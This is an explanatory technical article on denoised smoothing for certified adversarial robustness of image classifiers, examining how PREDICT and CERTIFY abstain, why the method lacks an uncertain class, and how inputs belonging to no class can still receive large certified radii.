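# Denoised smoothing without an uncertain class: certified classifiers that must always name a label

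## How denoised smoothing certifies a pretrained classifier

Denoised smoothing makes an image classifier provably stable under small changes to its input, without retraining it. The method takes a network already trained on ordinary photographs, places a noise-removing model (a denoiser) in front of it, and labels an image by majority vote over many noisy copies. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the changes to the image that are guaranteed to leave the winning label the same. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which gets its guarantee from an older technique called randomized smoothing.

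Each noisy copy counts as a vote for one of the original classifier's labels. A classifier for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, must choose among a thousand labels, none of which means "I do not know". How much this omission matters depends on what the vote guarantees.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a classifier go wrong. Randomized smoothing measures the size of a perturbation by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 could move a single value halfway from black to white, or shift a hundred values by about 13 of the usual 255 steps each.

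Start from a base classifier f, which can be any function that assigns a label to one image. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f returns most often when random noise lands on x:

g(x) = argmax over labels c of P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise is Gaussian and independent at every pixel value, with standard deviation σ. The probability P(f(x + ε) = c) is the vote share of label c at x. Write p_A for the vote share of the leading label and p_B for that of the runner-up. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already proposed the technique with a smaller guarantee when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same label for every image closer to x than

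R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The formula depends on a limit to how fast a label's vote share can change as the image changes. Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. So if a label has vote share p at x, its share at any image a distance r away is between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

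The lower limit comes from the base classifier that would lose the most A-votes when an attacker moves the image by a vector δ of length r, given that we know nothing about f except the share p of label A at x. The region this classifier labels A must hold probability p of the noise around x, and it should consist of points that are likely under that noise but unlikely under the noise around x + δ. Both noise distributions are Gaussian with equal width, so the ratio of those likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore a half-space, made up of every point behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For the region to hold probability p, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, measured along δ. The move brings the centre of the noise closer to that boundary by r, so the half-space then holds probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). An argument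 like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, shows that no other region loses more A-votes. The upper limit follows from the same reasoning, with the half-space on the side towards which the image moves.

The leading label remains the leading label as long as its lowest possible share exceeds the runner-up's highest possible share. Setting these two shares equal and solving for r gives R.

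If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. At half that distance, the top class still gets at least 74% of the vote and the runner-up at most 26%. At 0.64, both bounds reach 50%. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius would be 1.16. Doubling σ would double the radius if the vote shares stayed the same, but heavier noise makes f's predictions less consistent. This trade-off between accuracy and radius appears throughout the literature.

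The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may be a network of any size or even a random function. The theorem is also tight. Given only the two vote shares, some base classifier consistent with them has a smoothed label that changes just beyond R, so certifying a larger ball requires knowing more about f.

In practice nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on its share that holds with 99.9% confidence. It assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and it outputs ABSTAIN if the lower bound does not exceed one half. Sampling also caps the radius, at about 3.8σ for a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies and about 3.2σ for 10,000, a number commonly used on ImageNet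 to save computation. A classifier smoothed at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 copies therefore cannot certify any input at radius 1.0, however good it is.

The usual score is certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least that size. Abstentions count as errors, and so do correct labels with a smaller certified radius.

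### Why an ordinary classifier needs a denoiser

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a bad one gets a tiny radius or a wrong label. Ordinary classifiers are bad at labeling noisy images. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves almost every copy roughly 194 away from the original, some three hundred times the radius in the worked case. Cohen and colleagues write that natural images and their noisy versions have virtually disjoint distributions, so a network trained on clean pictures has not learned to classify the noisy inputs on which smoothing depends.

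When Salman and colleagues smoothed an unmodified ResNet-50, a standard image network, its certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 4%. Cohen and colleagues had earlier reached 49% by training the network on noisy images from the start. Their method requires training a separate network for each noise level, and it can't be used by someone who has access to a classifier only through a company's paid interface.

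Denoised smoothing leaves the pretrained classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it to clean its input. The theorem applies to any function, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as the base classifier. The certificate covers the smoothed version of this combination, not the pretrained classifier on its own.

The denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender added, whose distribution the defender knows exactly. It doesn't have to remove the attack, as earlier defences tried to do before stronger attacks broke them. If it removes the noise well enough for the classifier to keep returning the same label across noisy copies of the input, the vote shares determine a radius within which that label is certified.

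Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and tried two objectives. The first minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the original. The second, the stability objective, penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the denoised image differently from the clean one. The stability objective gave better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. This objective requires gradients from the classifier, so when the classifier's internals were hidden, they trained the denoiser against substitute networks. The results largely carried over on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 33% with full access to the classifier and 31% without. They also applied the method to four commercial image-labelling services.

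Still, 33% is well short of the 49% that a noise-trained network had reached a year earlier. The custom denoisers were the weak part.

### Noise, denoise, classify, vote

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of every strength. They used an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier without training either one.

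To certify one image, the procedure adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, rescales the noisy image, and passes it once through the diffusion model, which returns an estimate of the clean image. The classifier then labels the estimate. The procedure repeats these steps with fresh noise, 10,000 times for an ImageNet certificate, and counts the labels. The formula above gives the radius from the count.

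The rescaling is there because smoothing and diffusion models describe noise differently. Smoothing adds noise to the image and leaves the image at full strength. A diffusion model expects an input of the form √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise, where the timestep t says how far the corruption has gone and α_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as t increases. Multiplying the smoothing input by √α_t turns its noise variance into α_t σ², and this equals the 1 − α_t that the model expects exactly when

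σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

Because α_t decreases as t increases, each σ corresponds to one timestep t, which the model receives along with the image. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so smoothing noise of 0.5 on the usual scale is noise of 1 on the model's scale, and the matching timestep is the one with α_t = 0.5. For the same reason, a radius computed on the model's scale has to be halved before comparing it with other work.

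A denoiser works better when it receives the noise level as an input and when it is trained on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues added noise of σ = 0.5 to images, denoised them, and measured an unmodified classifier's accuracy on the results. Accuracy was 72.3% with a denoiser trained over the full noise range of a standard diffusion model, 60.1% with one trained only at σ = 0.5, and 16.2% with one trained only at σ = 0.25.

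Diffusion models normally work in hundreds of small steps. Each step estimates the finished image, blends that estimate with the current noisy image, and adds slightly less fresh noise than the step before. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate, which saves a lot of computation because each certificate requires denoising thousands of noisy copies. It also gave more accurate labels. They argue that the first estimate can already use all the information in the noisy image, and that adding more noise can only destroy information. The single-step images are blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while the full process produces sharper images with invented detail.

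Later evidence suggests that the fresh noise causes the harm, rather than the number of steps. In the same paper, a multi-step sampler that adds no noise beat one-step denoising on CIFAR-10 at every noise level tried, raising one classifier's accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%. These figures are for accuracy on denoised images, not certified accuracy, and the sampler needs 35 passes through the diffusion model for each copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs on 250 ImageNet images, counting an image if it received a correct label with any certified radius. One-step denoising came first at σ = 1.0, with 62.0%. At σ = 1.5 it scored 38.4%, against 46.8% for the paper's own multi-step design with five votes per noisy copy.

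Time usually determines the choice between one-step and multi-step denoising. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report that certifying a single ImageNet image took just under 4 minutes with one-step denoising and more than 52 minutes with DensePure, a multi-step method that also takes five votes per noisy copy. DensePure's certified accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher at radius 0.5 but slightly lower at radius 1.0.

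A denoised image differs from the original, however many denoising steps are used. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the one-step result as the clean image plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate of it. The same error in the estimate therefore does more harm at high noise. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, added noise to clean photographs and denoised them before passing them to a classifier built on DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model. Light noise was harmless, but heavy noise cut accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6% with the smallest version of the model and, even with the largest version, from 97.5% to 83.5%.

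### The record on ImageNet

Replacing the custom denoisers with the diffusion model raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 33% to 71.1%. The best earlier result by any certified method was 57%. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1%, while the best noise-trained networks exceeded 20%.

Some of the jump came from a better classifier. Carlini and colleagues used BEiT-large, which labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet validation images correctly and has far more parameters than a ResNet-50. When Lei and colleagues re-ran the method with a smaller classifier of 81.35% clean accuracy, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 61.0%. On CIFAR-10, where custom denoisers had reached 41%, the diffusion model gave 55.7% with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 63.0% with one pretrained on a larger collection. Most of the CIFAR-10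 gain seems to come from the denoiser, though the classifier's design had also changed.

Most work since 2022 has kept the diffusion model and changed the parts around it. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images but leaves out hallucinated ones, in which the denoiser has replaced the content of the original. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that misleads the classifier most after denoising and train on that. Lei and colleagues combine denoising and classification in one network. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) adds a second smoothed model that picks σ for each image, and proves that the certificate remains valid as long as the chosen σ is constant around the image.

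| Work | Year | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 49% | 37% | ResNet-50 trained on noisy images |
| Salman and colleagues | 2020 | 33% | 14% | custom denoiser, unmodified ResNet-50 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | diffusion model, unmodified BEiT-large |
| Jang and colleagues | 2024 | 71.9% | 60.1% | diffusion model, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 |
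| Lei and colleagues | 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | single network for both tasks |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2025 | 74% | 64% | diffusion model, fine-tuned BEiT-v2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | diffusion model, fine-tuned classifier, σ chosen per image |

The highest figure, 74%, is also the least certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured it on 100 images, with a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. Jang and colleagues used 1,000 images, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. This evidence does not establish which of the two methods is better at radius 0.5, or whether either clearly beats the 2022 result.

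Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different noise levels, classifiers and test images. The unmodified method of Carlini and colleagues scores 71.1% in their own paper, but 64.4% when re-run by Sun and colleagues, 62% by Hedayatnia and colleagues and 61.0% by Lei and colleagues. The unmodified method can also outperform the newer one in a re-run. Sun and colleagues report a relative gain of 8.6% at radius 0.5, but over an earlier scheme for varying the noise. In their own results, the plain method with σ fixed at 0.5 scores higher than their method's 60.6% at that radius, and it stays ahead at radii 1.0 and 1.5.

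Progress is clearer at larger radii. At radius 2.0, Jang and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 29.5% in 2022 to 39.4% while updating fewer than a million of the classifier's parameters.

Research in 2026 has turned to reducing computation and changing the kind of guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic calculation of how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard randomized smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) replaces smoothing with networks whose output provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate, which makes the guarantee deterministic. It objects that a smoothing certificate may be false, with a probability that researchers usually keep below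 0.1%, and that each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. The first objection matters mainly where a single false certificate would be intolerable, while the second applies wherever computing resources are limited.

Every test image behind these percentages belongs to one of ImageNet's thousand classes. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. From here on, the term usually means an input that belongs to none of the classes, such as a chest X-ray sent to a classifier of everyday objects. (Hedayatnia and colleagues also use it for denoised images that differ from the classifier's training data, which is a separate problem.) Certified accuracy doesn't measure how a smoothed classifier treats the X-ray, because it compares each answer with a correct label and the X-ray has none.

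## Declining for lack of votes and declining for lack of knowledge

The chest X-ray looks like a case for declining to answer, and denoised smoothing can decline. Carlini and colleagues' prediction algorithm returns "Abstain" when the vote is too close, a step they took from Cohen and colleagues.

The smoothed classifier g can return only the pretrained classifier's own labels, and ABSTAIN is not one of them. Salman and colleagues defined g this way, and Hedayatnia and colleagues still did five years later. A program returns ABSTAIN only when it has to estimate g(x) from a limited number of noisy copies and the sample is not enough to determine the label. This statistical abstention differs from an uncertain class, which would be an extra label that could receive votes from noisy copies the classifier could not identify.

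### PREDICT tests for a lead

Cohen and colleagues published two procedures. PREDICT returns a label, and CERTIFY returns a label and a certified radius. Both take an error rate α, usually 0.001.

PREDICT runs n noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and counts the labels. It keeps the two largest counts, n_A and n_B, and computes the probability that a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would split at least as unevenly as n_A to n_B, whichever side came out ahead. If this probability is α or less, PREDICT returns the most common label; otherwise it returns ABSTAIN.

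The test has to be two-sided because PREDICT picks the leading label after the votes are counted, and a label that leads in a sample probably has a larger share there than its true share. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, proved that a two-sided test is enough for any number of labels, so even a thousand labels require no heavier correction.

With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either returns g(x) or abstains. So α limits how often PREDICT returns a label other than g(x), not how often it is wrong about the image. If g labels a cat as a dog, returning "dog" counts as a success.

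Hung and Fithian illustrate the test with an opinion poll that contains both kinds of declining. In a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans published in February 2016, Donald Trump had about 276 votes and Ted Cruz about 214. A fair coin tossed 490 times would split at least that unevenly with probability 0.006. That is low enough to confirm Trump as the leader at the 5% level Hung and Fithian use, but PREDICT would abstain on the same counts at α = 0.001. The poll also let people answer "Don't know". Interviewing more people would help a pollster who finds the race too close to call, but the people without an opinion would still not have one. Denoised smoothing resembles a poll without a "Don't know" option. The analyst can still decline to name a winner, but every respondent has to pick a candidate.

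### CERTIFY requires a majority

CERTIFY uses one sample to select the likely leading label and a second to bound that label's share p_A from below. If the label appears k times in the second sample, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A is the smallest share at which k or more votes would occur with probability above α. This bound exceeds the true share with probability at most α. CERTIFY returns ABSTAIN unless the bound is above one half. It will also almost always return ABSTAIN if the first sample gives the wrong label, since a label that is not the true leader cannot hold more than half of the vote.

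With probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a label that g gives to every image within the stated radius.

The threshold is one half because, as a shortcut, the method credits all the remaining votes to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues justify this shortcut by observing that these votes typically go to one runner-up rather than spreading evenly over the other labels. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) adds noise to the network's weights as well as to the image, but its version of CERTIFY still returns ABSTAIN unless the lower bound exceeds 0.5.

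### Three votes at α = 0.001

The two procedures can return different results for the same image. The table shows what each returns when the sampled votes split exactly in the stated proportions.

| Vote | PREDICT, 100 copies | PREDICT, 10,000 copies | CERTIFY, 100 copies | CERTIFY, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | ABSTAIN | label | ABSTAIN | label, radius 0.21σ |
| 40/30/30 | ABSTAIN | label | ABSTAIN | ABSTAIN |
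| 100/0 | label | label | label, radius 1.5σ | label, radius 3.2σ |

PREDICT abstains on the 60/40 vote because a fair coin tossed 100 times splits at least that unevenly about 5.7% of the time, far more often than α allows. It would need a split of at least 67 to 33 to answer. With 10,000 copies, the counts are 6,000 and 4,000, which a fair coin practically never produces, so both procedures answer. The image is the same, and the base classifier is just as divided as before.

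A user who receives ABSTAIN can't keep drawing more copies and repeating the test until it returns a label, because each repetition adds another chance of error. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the standard certification procedure uses up its whole error allowance α in one test. Voráček's alternative updates the bounds as the votes arrive and keeps them all valid simultaneously with probability 1 − α. A program can then stop early when the result is clear and continue when it is close.

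In the 40/30/30 vote, the leader is well ahead of each rival but has no majority. With 100 copies, PREDICT compares 40 votes with 30 and abstains. With 1,000 copies, it compares 400 with 300 and returns the label, because a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven with probability of only about 0.0002. CERTIFY abstains with any number of copies, because its lower bound on the leader's share approaches the true value of 0.4, which is below one half.

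Yet g is stable around this image, since p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.3 give a radius of about 0.14σ. CERTIFY misses this radius because its upper bound on p_B is 0.6. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) instead computes a separate bound for every label and divides α among them. For a thousand labels and 10,000 copies, this certifies a radius of about 0.07σ in the 40/30/30 case, half the true value. Dividing α loosens each bound, so CERTIFY's method can still give a larger radius on some inputs, although the separate bounds did better in most of that paper's experiments. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces this loss by using the first sample to group the rarer labels, so that fewer bounds share α. Some of CERTIFY's abstentions therefore result only from a loose bound on p_B, even though the leading label is clear and stable.

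PREDICT can return a label with much less than 40% of the vote. Suppose one ImageNet label has 5% and 95 others have 1% each. With 10,000 copies, PREDICT would compare about 500 votes for the leader with little more than 100 for the runner-up and return the leader, while CERTIFY would abstain.

Both procedures answer when the vote is unanimous and there are enough copies. PREDICT needs at least 11. A fair coin would land the same way ten times out of ten with probability 0.002, which is too high for PREDICT to ever answer at this α with ten copies, the number Carlini and colleagues mention as an example for taking a majority vote.

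The content of the image plays no part in this. To show the largest radius that sampling can certify, Cohen and colleagues consider a base classifier that returns the same label for every input. Its smoothed version has an infinite true radius, and with enough noisy copies neither procedure would abstain on it. If that label were "toaster", the chest X-ray would be certified with the label "toaster".

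### What the margin of the vote reveals

Statistical abstention reflects a close vote among the known labels. PREDICT abstains when the two leading labels are too close for the sample to separate, and CERTIFY abstains when the leading label's share is below one half or too close to it. An uncertain class would indicate doubt that any known label fits. Every vote could go to that class, so the vote would not have to be close.

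Close votes do carry some information about mistakes. Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and varied the number of copies:

| Copies | Correct label | Wrong label | ABSTAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

When PREDICT used 10,000 copies instead of 100, abstentions fell by 11 percentage points, while correct labels rose by 4 points and wrong labels by 7. Most of the images on which it abstained at 100 copies were therefore ones that g gets wrong, as Cohen and colleagues note. An abstention at 100 copies could serve as a warning that takes little compute. But even at 100 copies, PREDICT gave a wrong label almost twice as often as it abstained, and abstentions catch fewer of g's mistakes as the estimate of g improves, until at 10,000 copies PREDICT returns nearly all of them as ordinary labels.

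The abstention rate also depends on the noise. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths a classifier of network traffic in two ways, with equal noise on every feature and with noise aligned to the assumed attack. On one benchmark, the smoothed classifier abstained on 44–68% of the samples with equal noise and on 8–14% with aligned noise. The traffic was the same, so the samples' familiarity can't explain the difference. On another benchmark, the smoothed classifier labelled only 30–42% of the samples correctly, and the paper attributes the low certified accuracy partly to wrong answers.

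An attacker can also cause abstentions. Cohen and colleagues describe a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius that leaves label A with just over half of the vote and label B with just under half. The certificate holds because g still returns A, but PREDICT will often abstain. They suggest that a variant of the theorem could certify a radius within which the top label stays ahead by a chosen margin. Methods for labelling single pixels make abstention part of the ideal classifier. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a version that gives a pixel an abstain label whenever its top vote share is not above a set threshold. That vote share still measures agreement among the known labels.

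### Low confidence on a single image

A classifier's output can also suggest uncertainty about a single noisy copy, before any vote. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities, one per label, that add up to 1. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) lists three common ways to measure uncertainty from these probabilities: the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, and the entropy, which is greatest when all labels are equally probable.

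The vote in denoised smoothing discards all three. Each copy contributes only its top label, so a label that wins with a probability of 0.35 counts as much as one that wins with 0.99. When Salman and colleagues certified the four commercial services, each service returned a ranked list of labels with confidence scores, and they kept only the top label. They use a classifier's full probabilities to train their denoisers, but not in the vote.

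High scores are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a clear vote. If the classifier gives "lampshade" a probability of 0.35 on every noisy copy of the X-ray, and every other label less, the vote is unanimous and the certified radius is the largest that sampling permits. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on half the noisy copies of another image and "dog" a probability of 0.99 on the other half, PREDICT abstains even though the top score is high on every copy.

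Keeping the scores would restore some information, but they may not show when the classifier lacks knowledge. Däubener and colleagues cite earlier findings that standard networks tend to be overconfident, with high top probabilities even on images that they misclassify or that lie outside the training distribution. Their method gives the classifier an additional output for high uncertainty scores, which they treat separately from abstention based on the sampling test.

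### Showing ABSTAIN or always returning a label

Whoever deploys a smoothed classifier has to decide whether to show users ABSTAIN. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose differently for different experiments in *Robust Privacy*, which uses certified radii to protect privacy. If every input within the radius gets the same label, someone who sees only the label can't tell which of those inputs produced it, beyond a small advantage that depends on α.

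Jin and colleagues' first experiment uses a dataset of 100,000 health insurance records. An attacker knows everything about a person except their age and tries to narrow it down from the label "high risk". The researchers report abstentions here because the radius is their measure of privacy, and a record that fails certification has no radius to report. Leaving the abstentions out would overstate the guarantee. As the noise σ rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the abstention rate on the same records rose from 0.09% to 8.12% with 1,000 votes from noisy copies, and from 0.03% to 3.63% with 5,000.

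In the second experiment, an attacker tries to reconstruct a person's face by sending synthetic images to a face classifier and watching how the label changes. Jin and colleagues always return the label with the most votes, without testing confidence. They argue that if the classifier could abstain, the attack might fail only because the attacker got no answers, and the experiment would not show whether smoothing hides the signal that the attack exploits. Smoothing cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 4% at σ = 0.1 with 100 copies. Jin and colleagues follow the same rule when they test whether an attacker can copy a model by querying it.

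Both choices suit what the experiments measure, but always returning a label means dropping the test, so α no longer limits how often the returned label differs from g(x). This could matter for close votes with 10 copies, the smaller of the two numbers that Jin and colleagues tried.

Jin and colleagues could switch ABSTAIN off without changing the noise, the base classifier or g. Removing an uncertain class would change g, because that class's votes would go to other classes. The face classifier in the second experiment distinguishes 1,000 people, so it assigned one of their identities to each of the attacker's synthetic images, although none of the images was a photograph of anyone.

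## What happens to an input that belongs to no class

The denoiser was trained on photographs of everyday objects, so its estimate of the clean chest X-ray is biased towards photographs of that kind. The classifier then has to give the estimate one of its thousand labels. No step compares the estimate with the original X-ray.

The denoiser's estimate only approximates the most likely clean image. Because it is trained to minimise squared error, it learns to return the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Under light noise, a few very similar images have nearly all the weight, so the average looks like one of them. One-step denoising produces blurry results under heavy noise because the average then blends many different images.

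### One cat and one dog

If each image is a single number, every step can be worked out exactly. Suppose that all cats in the training data are the number −1, all dogs are +1, and the two are equally common. A noisy copy of an input x is y = x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²). By Bayes' rule, the odds that y came from a dog and not a cat are

exp(−(y − 1)²/2σ²) / exp(−(y + 1)²/2σ²) = exp(2y/σ²).

The ideal denoiser averages +1 and −1 with the probabilities that these odds imply, and the average simplifies to

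D(y) = tanh(y/σ²).

With σ = 0.5 the denoiser is tanh(4y), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. The denoiser turns 0.25 into 0.76 and 1 into 0.9993, and its output never exceeds 1, however large y is.

The classifier labels positive numbers "dog" and negative numbers "cat". D(y) has the same sign as y, so a noisy copy y counts as a vote for "dog" exactly when y is above 0. The vote share of "dog" at x is therefore Φ(x/σ), and the certified radius is the distance between x and 0. The real dog at +1 gets 97.7% of the votes and a radius of 1.

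The input 4 is 3 away from the nearest training example, or six times the standard deviation of the noise, so it is as unfamiliar to this system as the X-ray is to a classifier of everyday objects. Its vote share for "dog" is Φ(8), which is within one part in a thousand trillion of 1. Its exact radius is 4, four times that of the real dog. The radius is larger because the input is farther from the cats, and being far from the dogs doesn't reduce it.

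Sampling reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. A unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of at most 3.2σ, which is 1.6 at σ = 0.5. The real dog would typically get about 9,770 votes and a certified radius of about 0.96.

The input 0 is also absent from the training data, but it lies halfway between the classes. Its votes split evenly, and both PREDICT and CERTIFY abstain at least 999 times in 1,000. Abstention therefore catches some foreign inputs, those near the boundary between two classes. This zone is narrow and shrinks as the number of copies grows. PREDICT usually abstains within about 0.2 of the midpoint with 100 copies, but only within about 0.02 with 10,000. For an input at 0.3, still far from both animals, 73% of the votes go to dog with 10,000 copies, and CERTIFY certifies it as a dog.

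### The gap that the vote discards

The noisy copies of the input 4 mostly lie between 3 and 5, and the denoiser turns practically all of them into 1. The gap y − D(y) between a noisy copy and its denoised version is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Here it averages 3, although the noise the defender added averages 0. For the real dog, the gap exceeds 1 in only about one copy in 44. A rule that flagged any copy with a gap above 1.5 would misjudge about one in 740 copies of either input.

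The classifier can't apply this rule, because it receives only D(y), not y. It can't use its own confidence instead, because the denoised copies of the input 4 are almost perfect dogs, while some denoised copies of the real dog are less clearly dogs. A confidence score computed after denoising would therefore be higher for the input 4 than for the real dog.

The same rule would fail on the input 0. Its noisy copies are already close to the classes compared with the size of the noise, and the gap is almost always below 0.54, which is nothing unusual for a real dog. But the defender also has the original input and can compare D(y) with x instead of y. The difference between x and D(y) is the reconstruction error. Squared and averaged over the noise, it separates all three inputs:

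| Input | Votes for "dog" | Exact radius | Result from 10,000 copies | Mean squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a real dog | 97.7% | 1 | "dog", radius about 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 4, beyond the dogs | almost 100% | 4 | "dog", radius 1.6 | 9.0 |
| 0, between the classes | 50% | 0 | ABSTAIN | 0.64 |

Denoised smoothing already computes D(y) for every copy, so measuring the reconstruction error, which the vote ignores, would cost almost nothing extra.

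### What two points on a line leave out

The problem looks worse when inputs can differ in more than one direction, as real images do. If the example has a second coordinate, with the cat at (−1, 0) and the dog at (1, 0), the ideal denoiser depends only on the first coordinate of y and always returns 0 for the second. Inputs at (1, 10) and (1, 1000) therefore get the same votes and the same radius as the real dog. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 coordinates, so an image that belongs to no class can differ from the training data in many ways that don't affect the label.

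The problem may be milder in practice. Pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can lie arbitrarily far beyond a class. With a thousand labels, the votes for an image that belongs to no class may also be spread across many of them, and CERTIFY abstains when no label has a majority.

The example's largest simplification is probably its ideal denoiser, which knows only two clean images and pulls every input towards them. A trained denoiser learns more general patterns, such as how edges and smooth areas look. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) cites earlier work in which learned denoisers adapt to the geometry of whatever input they receive, and shows denoisers trained on one dataset producing plausible reconstructions of images from another. Under light noise, a trained denoiser may well turn a noisy X-ray back into an X-ray. The classifier must then label an image that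 belongs to none of its classes, and the vote depends on whether it keeps choosing the same label across noisy copies.

Theory gives limited help with real denoisers. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that images recovered by a diffusion model stay within a bounded distance of the original with high probability. The bound depends on the size of the perturbation and the density of the training data. A foreign image lies where that density is close to zero, so this guarantee is likely to be weakest for such images.

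The example also makes classifying real cats and dogs look too easy. With equal numbers of each in the training data, the smoothed classifier labels both correctly at any noise level. If dogs instead make up 90% of the training data, the denoiser needs stronger evidence to return a cat, and the boundary moves from 0 to −1.1σ². At σ = 0.5, the real cat still gets 93% of the votes for "cat". At σ = 1, "dog" wins narrowly with 54%. At σ = 2, "dog" gets 96%, and the exact radius around this wrong label is 3.4. As the noise increases, the denoiser's output depends less on the input and more on which class is common in the training data, so the vote can be nearly unanimous for the wrong label.

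### Real denoisers on familiar images

Something like this happens with real diffusion models. Carlini and colleagues suggest that their method falls behind at large radii because diffusion models tend to "hallucinate" when the noise is extreme, adding signs of another class that fool the classifier. An unmodified classifier's accuracy on one-step denoised CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.5% at σ = 0.25 to 44.8% at σ = 1.0.

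That decline fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since a blurred image can also be mislabeled without any invented content. The paper's pictures of invented detail also come from multi-step denoising, while the method uses a single step. Carlini and colleagues describe multi-step denoising as handing part of the classification task to the denoiser, because the denoiser determines how the image is filled in. This also applies to the 90% example, where the denoiser has in effect determined the label "dog" before the classifier receives the image.

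In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) sorted the errors of smoothed classifiers by the vote share of the winning label. They call an error over-smoothing if the share is at most one half, because the noise has destroyed too much information for the noisy copies of the input to agree. They call it over-confidence if the share is above one half, and attribute it to biases of the denoiser, such as associating a background with a particular class.

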